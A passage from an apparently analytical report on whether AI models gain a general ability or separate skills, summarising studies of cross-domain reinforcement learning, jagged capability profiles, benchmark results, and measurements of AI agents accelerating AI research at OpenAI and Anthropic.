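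Robot control looks like a better test, since language models learn mostly from text and images. Specialist robot models learn from demonstrations, and Google trained RT-2 on 130,000 of them, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and promoted its skill at using computers and making 3D models. People then tried it on robots, and it briefly ranked above the specialists on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark. By late November, language models held the top two places in the robot ranking described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

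Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted every task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing the right melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

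Five practice runs is very few, which suggests that the models already had a lot of useful ability. It is unclear how much of that ability came from training on robots. OpenAI employs robotics researchers, and its models could also have learned from robot code and manuals on the internet. This case therefore can't show that a general model mastered a field it hadn't been trained on.

A general model may also leave part of a task to a specialist. In tests by Anthropic, language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, and did better when they supervised a controller that had already learned how to move. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a contest in which four general models beat specialist robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialist at physical tasks such as opening doors and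 pouring. One model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after the testers told it to use the handles.

### Training on mathematics alone

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a model themselves. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) began *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by comparing more than 20 existing reasoning models. They found that most models that were good at math had not improved at other things. Most of those that had improved were trained with reinforcement learning.

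Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B, only on about 47,000 math problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model. They tested both on four math benchmarks, four tests of other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine) and four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. The table gives the average scores.

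| Tests | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model's average on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

About two-thirds of the model's average gain of 21 points in reasoning outside math came from one planning test, ACPBench, on which its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. On the other three tests it gained an average of 9.5 points, so the overall average overstates how broadly the gain in math carried over to other kinds of reasoning.

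Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index. They divide the gain on each test by the score before training, average these relative gains within each group of tests, and express the average for other reasoning as a percentage of the average for math. The reinforcement-learning model's index was about 80 percent. Relative gains are larger when the starting score is low, and the rise on ACPBench counts as 511 percent. Without that test, the index falls to about 15 percent.

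The low starting score may be misleading. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same pretrained model and nearly the same problems. They measured an ACPBench score of 54.3 before training, rather than 10.7, and found that training raised it by 12 points rather than 55. Pretrained models often fail to give answers in the form a test requires, so their scores depend a lot on how researchers run the test.

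They also trained a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same math problems. Qwen improved on 8 of the 14 tests outside math, and Gemma on only 4. On 8 of the 14, one model improved while the other got worse. For example, Qwen's score for using software tools fell from 31 to 23, while Gemma's rose from 43 to 53. Unlike Qwen, Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, and it gained only 2 to 4 points on most of the math tests, so it had less improvement to transfer. Even so, if math training strengthened a single general ability, the two models' scores should not have moved in opposite directions on so many tests.

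### Skills that need their own training

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, studied six domains: math, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. For each domain, they trained a separate copy of a Qwen2.5 model on 3,000 problems, then tested every copy on all six domains. Results were similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

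Performance in math, programming and science improved even when the training came from another domain, but performance in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only with training in the same domain. Training in other domains raised scores much more on easy math and programming tests than on the hardest tests in those subjects.

They also trained models on all 92,000 of their problems and compared them with models that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen2.5 base on math alone. One of those math models beat their 32-billion-parameter model on a competition math test, by 47.5 percent to 34.9. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house, their model scored 45 percent and the math model less than 1 percent. The puzzle test gives partial credit, so even careless guesses should earn a few points. The math model's score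 was probably so low partly because it didn't give its answers in the required form.

The clearest numbers come from *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems were all about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained.

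| Trained on | Math test | Science test | Puzzle test | Logic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +25.7 | +9.0 | +3.8 | +9.0 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +2.3 | +3.6 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +26.7 | +12.8 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +3.4 | +76.6 |

The model's math score rose by at least 18 points whatever it practiced, and practice on knights and knaves puzzles helped almost as much as practice on math. But its logic score, which reached 98 percent after training on logic, was no more than 33 percent after any other training.

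Training on other subjects raised the model's science scores, but it may have taught the model little more than to give an answer. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so random guessing would get 25 percent. The model started at about 10 percent, presumably because it often failed to finish with a usable answer. It reached 20 percent after training on math, 22 percent after logic and 29 percent after puzzles, all close to chance or below it. Only the copy trained on science, at 37 percent, clearly did better than chance.

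Some later experiments found more transfer. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model trained only on puzzles after pretraining, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The share of very hard math problems it could solve within 32 attempts rose from 16 to 36 percent. This gain is impressive because a model can't solve such problems just by learning to format its answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports gains for nine of twelve combinations of training and test domain. Writing database queries was the most isolated skill.

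Transfer seems weaker when a model has to act over many steps. *Gym-V* (2026) tested models on visual tasks and found that training on one broad category often helped with others. For example, training on logic tasks raised scores in the cognition category by 11 points. But training models on one game usually helped them little on another, and some got worse.

### How practice in one subject can help in another

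One explanation is that training makes better use of what a model has already learned. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect, as do Yang and colleagues, that math performance improves so easily because the pretraining data contains so much math. Knights-and-knaves puzzles are much rarer in ordinary text.

Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model in Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment solved 16 percent of the problems from a 2024 math competition on a single try and 66 percent when given 64 tries. After training on math, it solved 33 percent on a single try and 74 percent with 64. The gain on a single try was about twice as large as the gain with 64, which suggests that much of the improvement was in reliably finding solutions the model could already reach. Reliability doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. On a planning task called BoxNet, the share of problems the model could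 solve in 1,024 tries rose from 34 to 51 percent, even though it had practiced only math.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training a model on ordinary chat requests, with another model grading its replies, improved its math nearly as much as training it on math problems. The chat requests are unlikely to have taught it much new math.

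A second explanation is that models learn habits that are useful in many subjects, such as checking an answer or going back after a mistake. The checking program that o3 wrote is one example. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes another, in which a small model was trained on games to compare possible moves and their consequences. Its win rate in games it had never practiced rose from 15 to 45 percent.

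Habits like these may depend more on the method of solution than on the subject. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, trained five models on worked solutions that shared either the topic or the method of the test problems. For example, if a probability problem is best solved by counting the same thing in two ways, a model could practice on other probability problems or on problems from another field that use that method. Sharing the method helped more in all 40 comparisons. This is close to Thorndike and Woodworth's idea that learning transfers between tasks that share elements.

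Cheng, Huang and colleagues turn the idea into a mathematical model. They assume that a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training changes how often it picks each strategy on the practice problems, and the change carries over to a new problem depending on how much the two kinds of problem overlap in the model's internal features (the patterns of activity that represent a problem inside the network). For a single practice problem, the rule is:

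new share of a strategy ∝ old share × (share in practice after training / share in practice before)^c

Here c measures the overlap, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model starts out using algebra half the time and trial and error the other half, on both the practice problem and a new one. Training then raises the share of algebra on the practice problem to 90 percent.

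1. Algebra's share in practice has been multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the share of trial and error by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.
2. If c is 0.5, the multipliers for the new problem are the square roots of these, about 1.34 and 0.45.
3. Algebra is now three times as likely as trial and error on the new problem, so its share rises from 50 to 75 percent.

The chance of picking the right strategy rises from 50 to 75 percent if the new problem needs algebra, and falls to 25 percent if it needs trial and error. With no overlap (c = 0), the chance stays at 50 percent. The same mechanism can therefore produce both transfer and loss, which would explain why Qwen and Gemma, which started with different habits, responded so differently to the same math problems.

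The rule comes from a simplified model, but real solutions changed in roughly this way. On 240 questions, with equal numbers of answers before and after training, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the 16 earlier attempts at that question, though some of these strategies may have been rare rather than new.

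A model can also learn skills outside the subject of its practice problems. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) examines training in which a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model corrects them. Practice on programming or science questions improved the student's math, apparently because the corrections passed on some of the teacher's mathematical ability.

### Narrow rewards and forgetting

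Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, rewarding a model for answers that a program marked correct improved its open-ended writing only up to a point, whatever requests it practiced on. Larger gains required rewarding the quality of its open-ended replies.

Rewards can also be narrow because the problems are too similar. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of a model on math problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The second copy scored 6 points higher than the first on a competition test but 9 points lower on an easy programming test. It may have picked up habits that suit hard problems and applied them where a simple answer would do.

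Imitation training has a similar effect on a larger scale. Huan and colleagues asked their models to write an email telling a boss that the user was quitting, then counted the words and symbols in each reply that the original model would have ranked differently. There were 14 in the reply from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 158 in the reply from the one trained by imitation. The 158 included "Wait" six times, along with "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation but not in a resignation email. This helps explain why imitation training cut the average score on tests that need little reasoning by more than half.

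Models can also forget one subject while learning another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on math, its science score fell from 38 to 25 percent, which is no better than guessing. When they trained on math first, the science score was 41 percent. Mixing the subjects avoided most of the damage. A model trained on math, science and logic together scored 80 percent in math, 40 percent in science and 95 percent in logic, compared with 83, 38 and 88 percent for three models each trained on one subject.

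### A general recipe and a general ability

A general recipe is a training method that works in any subject for which someone supplies practice. A general ability is a model's ability to do well in subjects it hasn't practiced. AlphaZero had a general recipe but not a general ability. People easily confuse the two because either can produce a machine that is good at everything.

The evidence for a general training recipe is very strong. The same kind of reinforcement learning improved models at math, programming, science, logic and questions about tables, with changes only to the practice problems and how they were graded. These subjects interfere little when a model practices them together, so one network can learn all of them. AlphaZero was never trained to play several games with one network.

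The evidence for a general ability is more mixed. Models do carry habits from puzzles to hard math and from some games to others, which is more than brain training has achieved in people. But the gains are largest and most reliable in subjects the model had already seen in pretraining, so reinforcement learning may be drawing out an existing ability. A defender of the unitary view could reply that pretraining built the general ability and later training only releases it. In that case, practice on math should also have released an ability to solve knights-and-knaves puzzles, which need no specialized knowledge. Math practice raised the puzzle score by only 9 points, while practice on the puzzles themselves raised it by 77.

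These models were small and were trained on a few thousand problems after pretraining. Larger models may transfer more, and the humanoid results are weak evidence that they do. To settle the question, researchers would need to test a model on a subject absent from both pretraining and later training, but pretraining on much of the internet covers almost every subject people care about.

For self-improving AI, the difference between a general ability and a general training recipe is mainly in how much work training takes. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn 50 occupations. If the model can acquire a general ability, training it for a few might be enough for all 50. If the developer has only a general recipe, they need 50 sets of practice tasks, each with a reliable way of marking the results. A better recipe would still speed up all 50, even if Hanson is right that the value lies in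 many separate tools. An AI system might write the practice tasks itself, but marking them is easy only in some fields. A computer can invent a knights-and-knaves puzzle and mark the answer in a fraction of a second, but finding out whether a business plan was good may take years.

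## Jagged profiles in AI models

If models improve mostly at what they practice, their abilities should be uneven. Researchers call a model's profile jagged when it is very strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find similar or easier. The image comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between these two kinds of tasks a "jagged technological frontier". A year later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy began using the term "jagged intelligence".

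### How uneven the models are

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It uses a theory of human intelligence that builds on Carroll's hierarchy to list ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
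| Math | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for math and none for storing new memories, which people do constantly. The scale probably understates how uneven the models were, because a model far better than an educated adult at math still gets only the maximum of 10 points. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so the table no longer describes the best ones.

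Newer models still get some simple things wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 sets of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times. The top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. The same five models averaged 86 percent on that measure.

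Some drop is inevitable, because a model that was right 97 percent of the time and made random errors would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 percent of the time (0.97^16). The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 percent on a single try and 97.9 percent when one correct answer in four tries was enough. Extra tries hardly helped, so its few failures seem to come from questions it consistently gets wrong rather than from occasional slips.

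Across all 18 models, 73 percent of wrong answers came from visual perception errors, mostly misjudging positions and directions or miscounting objects. These error rates don't apply to everyday use because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on complete, real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's.

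One weak skill can ruin a project, so a jagged model may do badly on this index even if most of its skills are excellent. Suppose a project requires ten skills, and a model succeeds at nine of them 99 percent of the time and at the tenth 40 percent. It will complete about 37 percent of such projects. Raising the tenth skill to 90 percent would increase that to 82 percent. A rapid rise in the index could therefore come from broad improvement or from fixing a few weaknesses.

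Ethan Mollick, who worked on the consultant experiment, described the best models of April 2025 as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to work out where AI could help. By November 2026, he considered Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer.

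Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard into a game console, and it wrote six working games on the first try, apparently without any public instructions to follow. It also recreated a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the result, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game. Fable also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

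Jaggedness still includes simple errors when AI models answer questions about images. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2 was right 93 percent of the time on a single try, but its chance of 16 correct answers in a row on visual questions was only 62 percent. Mollick's conclusion that jaggedness is no longer about simple errors may be true of the writing and programming he asked for.

### Why a general factor and a jagged profile can coexist

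A set of models can easily have jagged profiles and still show a strong general factor in their benchmark scores.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 |
| B | 92 | 20 |
| C | 94 | 30 |

Each 2-point increase on test 1 comes with a 10-point increase on test 2, so the scores correlate perfectly and one factor describes all the variation. But every model scores at least 64 points higher on test 1. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap because its calculation subtracts each test's average and divides by its spread, which turns both sets of scores into −1, 0 and 1.

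Two tests can also be uncorrelated even when every model is about equally good at both. For example, four models might score (70, 70), (70, 72), (72, 70) and (72, 72) on the two tests.

Real scores look more like the first example. Across Kelly and colleagues' 18 models, a model's chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row on math and rule-following questions correlates at about 0.87 with its chance of doing so on visual questions. Yet all 18 models did better on the math and rule-following questions, averaging 81 percent against 54 percent on the visual ones.

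*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture in somewhat older models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers asked each model for as many different, sensible answers as possible to open-ended questions. Scores on general and scientific questions correlated at 0.76, but the models ranked differently on the two kinds of question. The strongest models were also the most uneven, producing a great many ideas for some scientific questions and very few for others.

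A jagged profile is therefore only weak evidence against the unitary view. It shows that a model need not be equally good at everything, but a single capacity could still produce both scores in the first example if test 2 requires more of it.

### The human yardstick

Whether test 2 is unusually hard depends on whom we compare the models with. Model A looks very jagged if people score about 50 on both tests, but ordinary if they score 90 and 10, as it does. Critics can therefore object that jaggedness only measures how far an AI's profile differs from a human one, and that people would look just as jagged compared with an AI.

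Kelly and colleagues' results support this objection. People answered 84 percent of the visual questions correctly but only 76 percent of those about math and rule-following, while models scored 83 percent on the visual questions and 98 percent on the others. People worked without calculators and answered a larger set of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable, not the scores themselves. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, meaning that the categories people found harder tended to be easier for models. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Three of the four people asked to list the capital letters in a sentence left one out or added one.

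People got 90.8 percent of the final set of questions right on a single try, a lower score than the top five models. If their errors were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21 percent of the time. But human errors probably cluster too, and Kelly and colleagues never tested people repeatedly, so we don't know how consistent people would be.

The objection seems right that jaggedness doesn't rule out general intelligence. An AI that miscounts keys may still have it, just as a person who can't multiply large numbers does. But some unevenness appears even without comparing models to people. In one of Kelly and colleagues' spatial reasoning sets, the models got one version wrong in 78 of 108 tries and the other three versions wrong in only 11 of 324 combined. All four versions were supposed to require the same reasoning, so a model with that skill should have done about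 equally well on each.

### What makes profiles jagged

One likely cause is uneven training data. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates this with a small language model and the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. Bhatia scrambled a million boards at random, had a program solve them, and trained the model to predict the program's moves. The model then solved 99.9 percent of new random boards.

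But it failed on a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. In both cases it gave its early mistakes a probability of more than 97 percent.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included no easy ones. Every training solution did pass through a board one move from the end, so the model had seen the last step a million times, but it had never started there. A person who can solve hard boards can also solve easy ones because they understand the goal, whereas the model had learned only what to do after a typical start. This is one tiny model trained on one puzzle. Large models have far more varied data, but they may fail in the same way on tasks that are rare in that data.

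Gans models uneven knowledge more abstractly, as an AI that knows the answers at scattered points and has to guess between them. Its errors are largest in the middle of the widest gaps. He compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone walking across covers 80 percent of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Users similarly run into an AI's weaknesses more often than its average quality suggests.

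Doubling the number of supports reduces the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The whole bridge is safer, but the walker still covers 80 percent of the distance on the longer spans. Gans infers that scaling up AI improves its overall reliability without making it less jagged in relative terms. This follows from his assumption that new knowledge is added everywhere at the same rate, whereas developers can target known gaps. Still, his model is a useful counterexample to the idea that jagged profiles must come from separately built skills, because it produces a jagged profile even though performance everywhere depends on a single quantity, the density of knowledge.

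Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, attribute uneven skills to what training rewards. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces its errors on the training objective. Skills that strongly affect the objective get most of the adjustment, and skills that hardly affect it stay weak. Because total training is limited, devoting more of it to one skill leaves less for the others, unless the skills are coupled, meaning that the same adjustments improve both.

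This explanation fits the gaps that Mollick noticed, since a computer can't easily tell whether a website about poetry is joyless. But Shu and Wei's theory doesn't specify how strongly skills are coupled, which is the main dispute between the unitary and bundle views. The theory does make testable claims, for example that uneven adjustment early in training will predict a jagged profile later.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that AI models lack some abilities because those abilities leave little trace in the training data. Text rarely records how the writer noticed a mistake or decided to try something else. The missing abilities they list include monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategies, learning throughout life, common sense and understanding other people's feelings. They propose training models on records of how people think, such as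 eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity.

In one test, leading models from late 2025 were asked to build an app for practicing simple chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of good code, but usually included positions that break the rules of chess. Even after repeated failures, Claude Code, the system used in the test, didn't check the positions with the chess software it had already loaded.

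Hendrycks and colleagues' table supports part of this list, since both GPT models scored zero for storing new memories. But o3 learned to check its own programs through reinforcement learning, without any recordings of human thought, so at least some of these abilities can develop in other ways. Missing data also can't easily explain the visual errors, because developers have enormous numbers of images. Mineault and colleagues reproduce a classification that rates visual perception as mastered by AI, but scene understanding and spatial representation as only partly solved.

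### Whether the gaps close together

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026) quotes Mollick wondering, "a bit anxiously", how long the phase of Jagged AGI will last. That depends partly on how the gaps between skills close. It would favor the unitary view if better pretraining narrowed all the gaps at once, with no special work on any of them, and the bundle view if each gap closed only after developers trained that skill.

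Abilities improved unevenly from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Reasoning rose by 7 points and math by 6, while speed and both kinds of long-term memory didn't improve. The difference between the highest and lowest scores grew from 8 points to 10.

More recent models give a different impression. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) wrote that Fable's first version was better "across the board on every task", though that was one user's judgment. Kelly and colleagues' results allow a more careful comparison. The table shows the estimated chance, in percent, that an earlier and a later model from the same company would each get 16 answers in a row right.

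| Models | Math and rules | Reasoning and language | Spatial | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Gemini 4 Carbon | 81, then 98 | 43, then 84 | 31, then 73 | 21, then 70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, then 5.2 | 71, then 83 | 82, then 83 | 33, then 74 | 31, then 62 |
| GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | 93, then 98 | 89, then 89 | 84, then 90 | 74, then 90 |

In all three cases, the gap between the best and worst categories shrank, partly because scores near 100 have little room to rise. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, don't have this limit. For the Gemini models, the odds rose about sixfold to ninefold in every category, as one would expect if a single improvement had raised them all. For the Claude models, the odds rose almost sixfold on spatial questions and fourfold on visual ones, but only doubled in math and hardly changed in reasoning.

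These comparisons are rough because each category has only 18 to 51 sets of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores may also be too low because it was one of the models whose failures Kelly and colleagues used to choose the questions. Even if a model improved equally at every skill, the gains could have come from separate work on each one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists coding, reasoning and vision among the areas in which Fable 5.2 improved, but outsiders can't tell whether one change improved them all.

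Changing how long a model reasons before it answers is a cleaner test because the model's training stays the same. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on math and rule-following, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision. Across all 18 models, high effort raised scores by an average of 30 points on logical deduction and 2 on object counting. The models probably misread the image before they start to reason about it, and longer reasoning can't recover what they missed. Reasoning is therefore a shared resource for many tasks, but perception can still limit performance, much as process overlap theory suggests for people.

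Some gaps matter much more than others for self-improving AI. A system that miscounts keys in a photograph might still be an excellent AI researcher, but one that can't notice its own mistakes or remember what it learned last week would struggle with almost any long project. If developers could add either ability, performance could rise on many tasks at once, even if most of the system's other skills still needed their own training.

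## AI research as a test of self-improvement

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research, so it is possible to check which of the skills involved are improving. There are many of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, uses a classification by Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases:

- Decide: choose what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
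- Design: come up with research ideas and plan the engineering.
- Build: write code and assemble datasets.
- Run: carry out training and tests, and keep the hardware working.
- Analyze: interpret experiments and study how models behave.
- Communicate: report findings, give feedback and pass on decisions.

If general intelligence is one capacity, an AI system that gets much better at some AI research skills should get better at the rest too. If it is a bundle of specialized skills, the system could become excellent at building and running experiments while people still had to decide which experiments to run.

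OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by type of work and found that every category had grown between January and August 2026. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. That fraction probably understates the agents' influence, since a decision about which project to pursue may take a paragraph while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Growth in every category shows that researchers are using agents more, but it doesn't show that the agents are getting better at everything.

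### Success rates at OpenAI

On November 18 OpenAI published a follow-up, also called *Research acceleration*, with the subtitle "The jagged frontier". It estimates how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures by how long a person would need:

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
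|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success roughly tripled for the shorter tasks and rose about 3.6-fold for the longer ones, so agents improved by similar amounts at both lengths. The type of work made a much larger difference, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

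This gap is a little surprising, because the weak skill is a kind of programming, and a computer can check whether such code works and how fast it runs. So easy checking can't fully explain what agents do well. Agents may do poorly here because the code depends on details of OpenAI's own hardware and software that appear nowhere in public text, or because the tasks are harder. The two percentages also describe levels at only one time, so finding out whether the skills improve together would require tracking both for several months.

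Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, which makes changes in the agents' success rate hard to interpret. Suppose agents succeed at 60 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each, so the overall rate is 40 percent. If the agents improve to 80 and 30 percent, but researchers respond by making four-fifths of the delegated tasks hard, the rate is still 40 percent. If instead the agents don't improve, but researchers learn to make nine out of ten delegated tasks easy, the rate rises to 56 percent.

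Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this problem, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's September report describes researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, so the true improvement may well be larger than the table suggests. But researchers probably don't delegate tasks they think agents would ruin, so an agent's inability to do those tasks doesn't lower its score.

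Requiring success without help is also a strict standard. According to the September report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Some of these interventions may have taken a researcher a minute, while others may have supplied the idea that made the task possible.

### Time horizons and judgment

METR avoids the delegation problem by choosing the tasks itself. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) reported in January that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which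 are largely software tasks. The horizon grows a little over threefold in a year at the older rate and about tenfold at the newer one.

Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, yet OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models were different. One difference is that a test task needs clear instructions and a definite way to tell success from failure, while a researcher's request may leave out things any colleague would know, and what counts as success may become clear only during the work. If this is the main reason for the gap, agents' technical skill is ahead of their understanding of what people want from a piece of research.

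METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, describes two. Models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, by contrast, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

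A likely cause is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can mark each attempt immediately. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

The weaker skills are improving, however. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of Anthropic's least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is a large gain on work with vague instructions, but the work is still programming, which Anthropic has trained its models on heavily. Either view could explain the gain, since ability may have spread from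 clear tasks to vague ones, or Anthropic may have started training its models on vague ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Success at separate tasks doesn't show how much faster the research as a whole is going. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, attempts to measure that. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

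The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

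The case for a lasting change in the pace of AI progress depends heavily on unreleased models, which nobody outside the labs can test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change.

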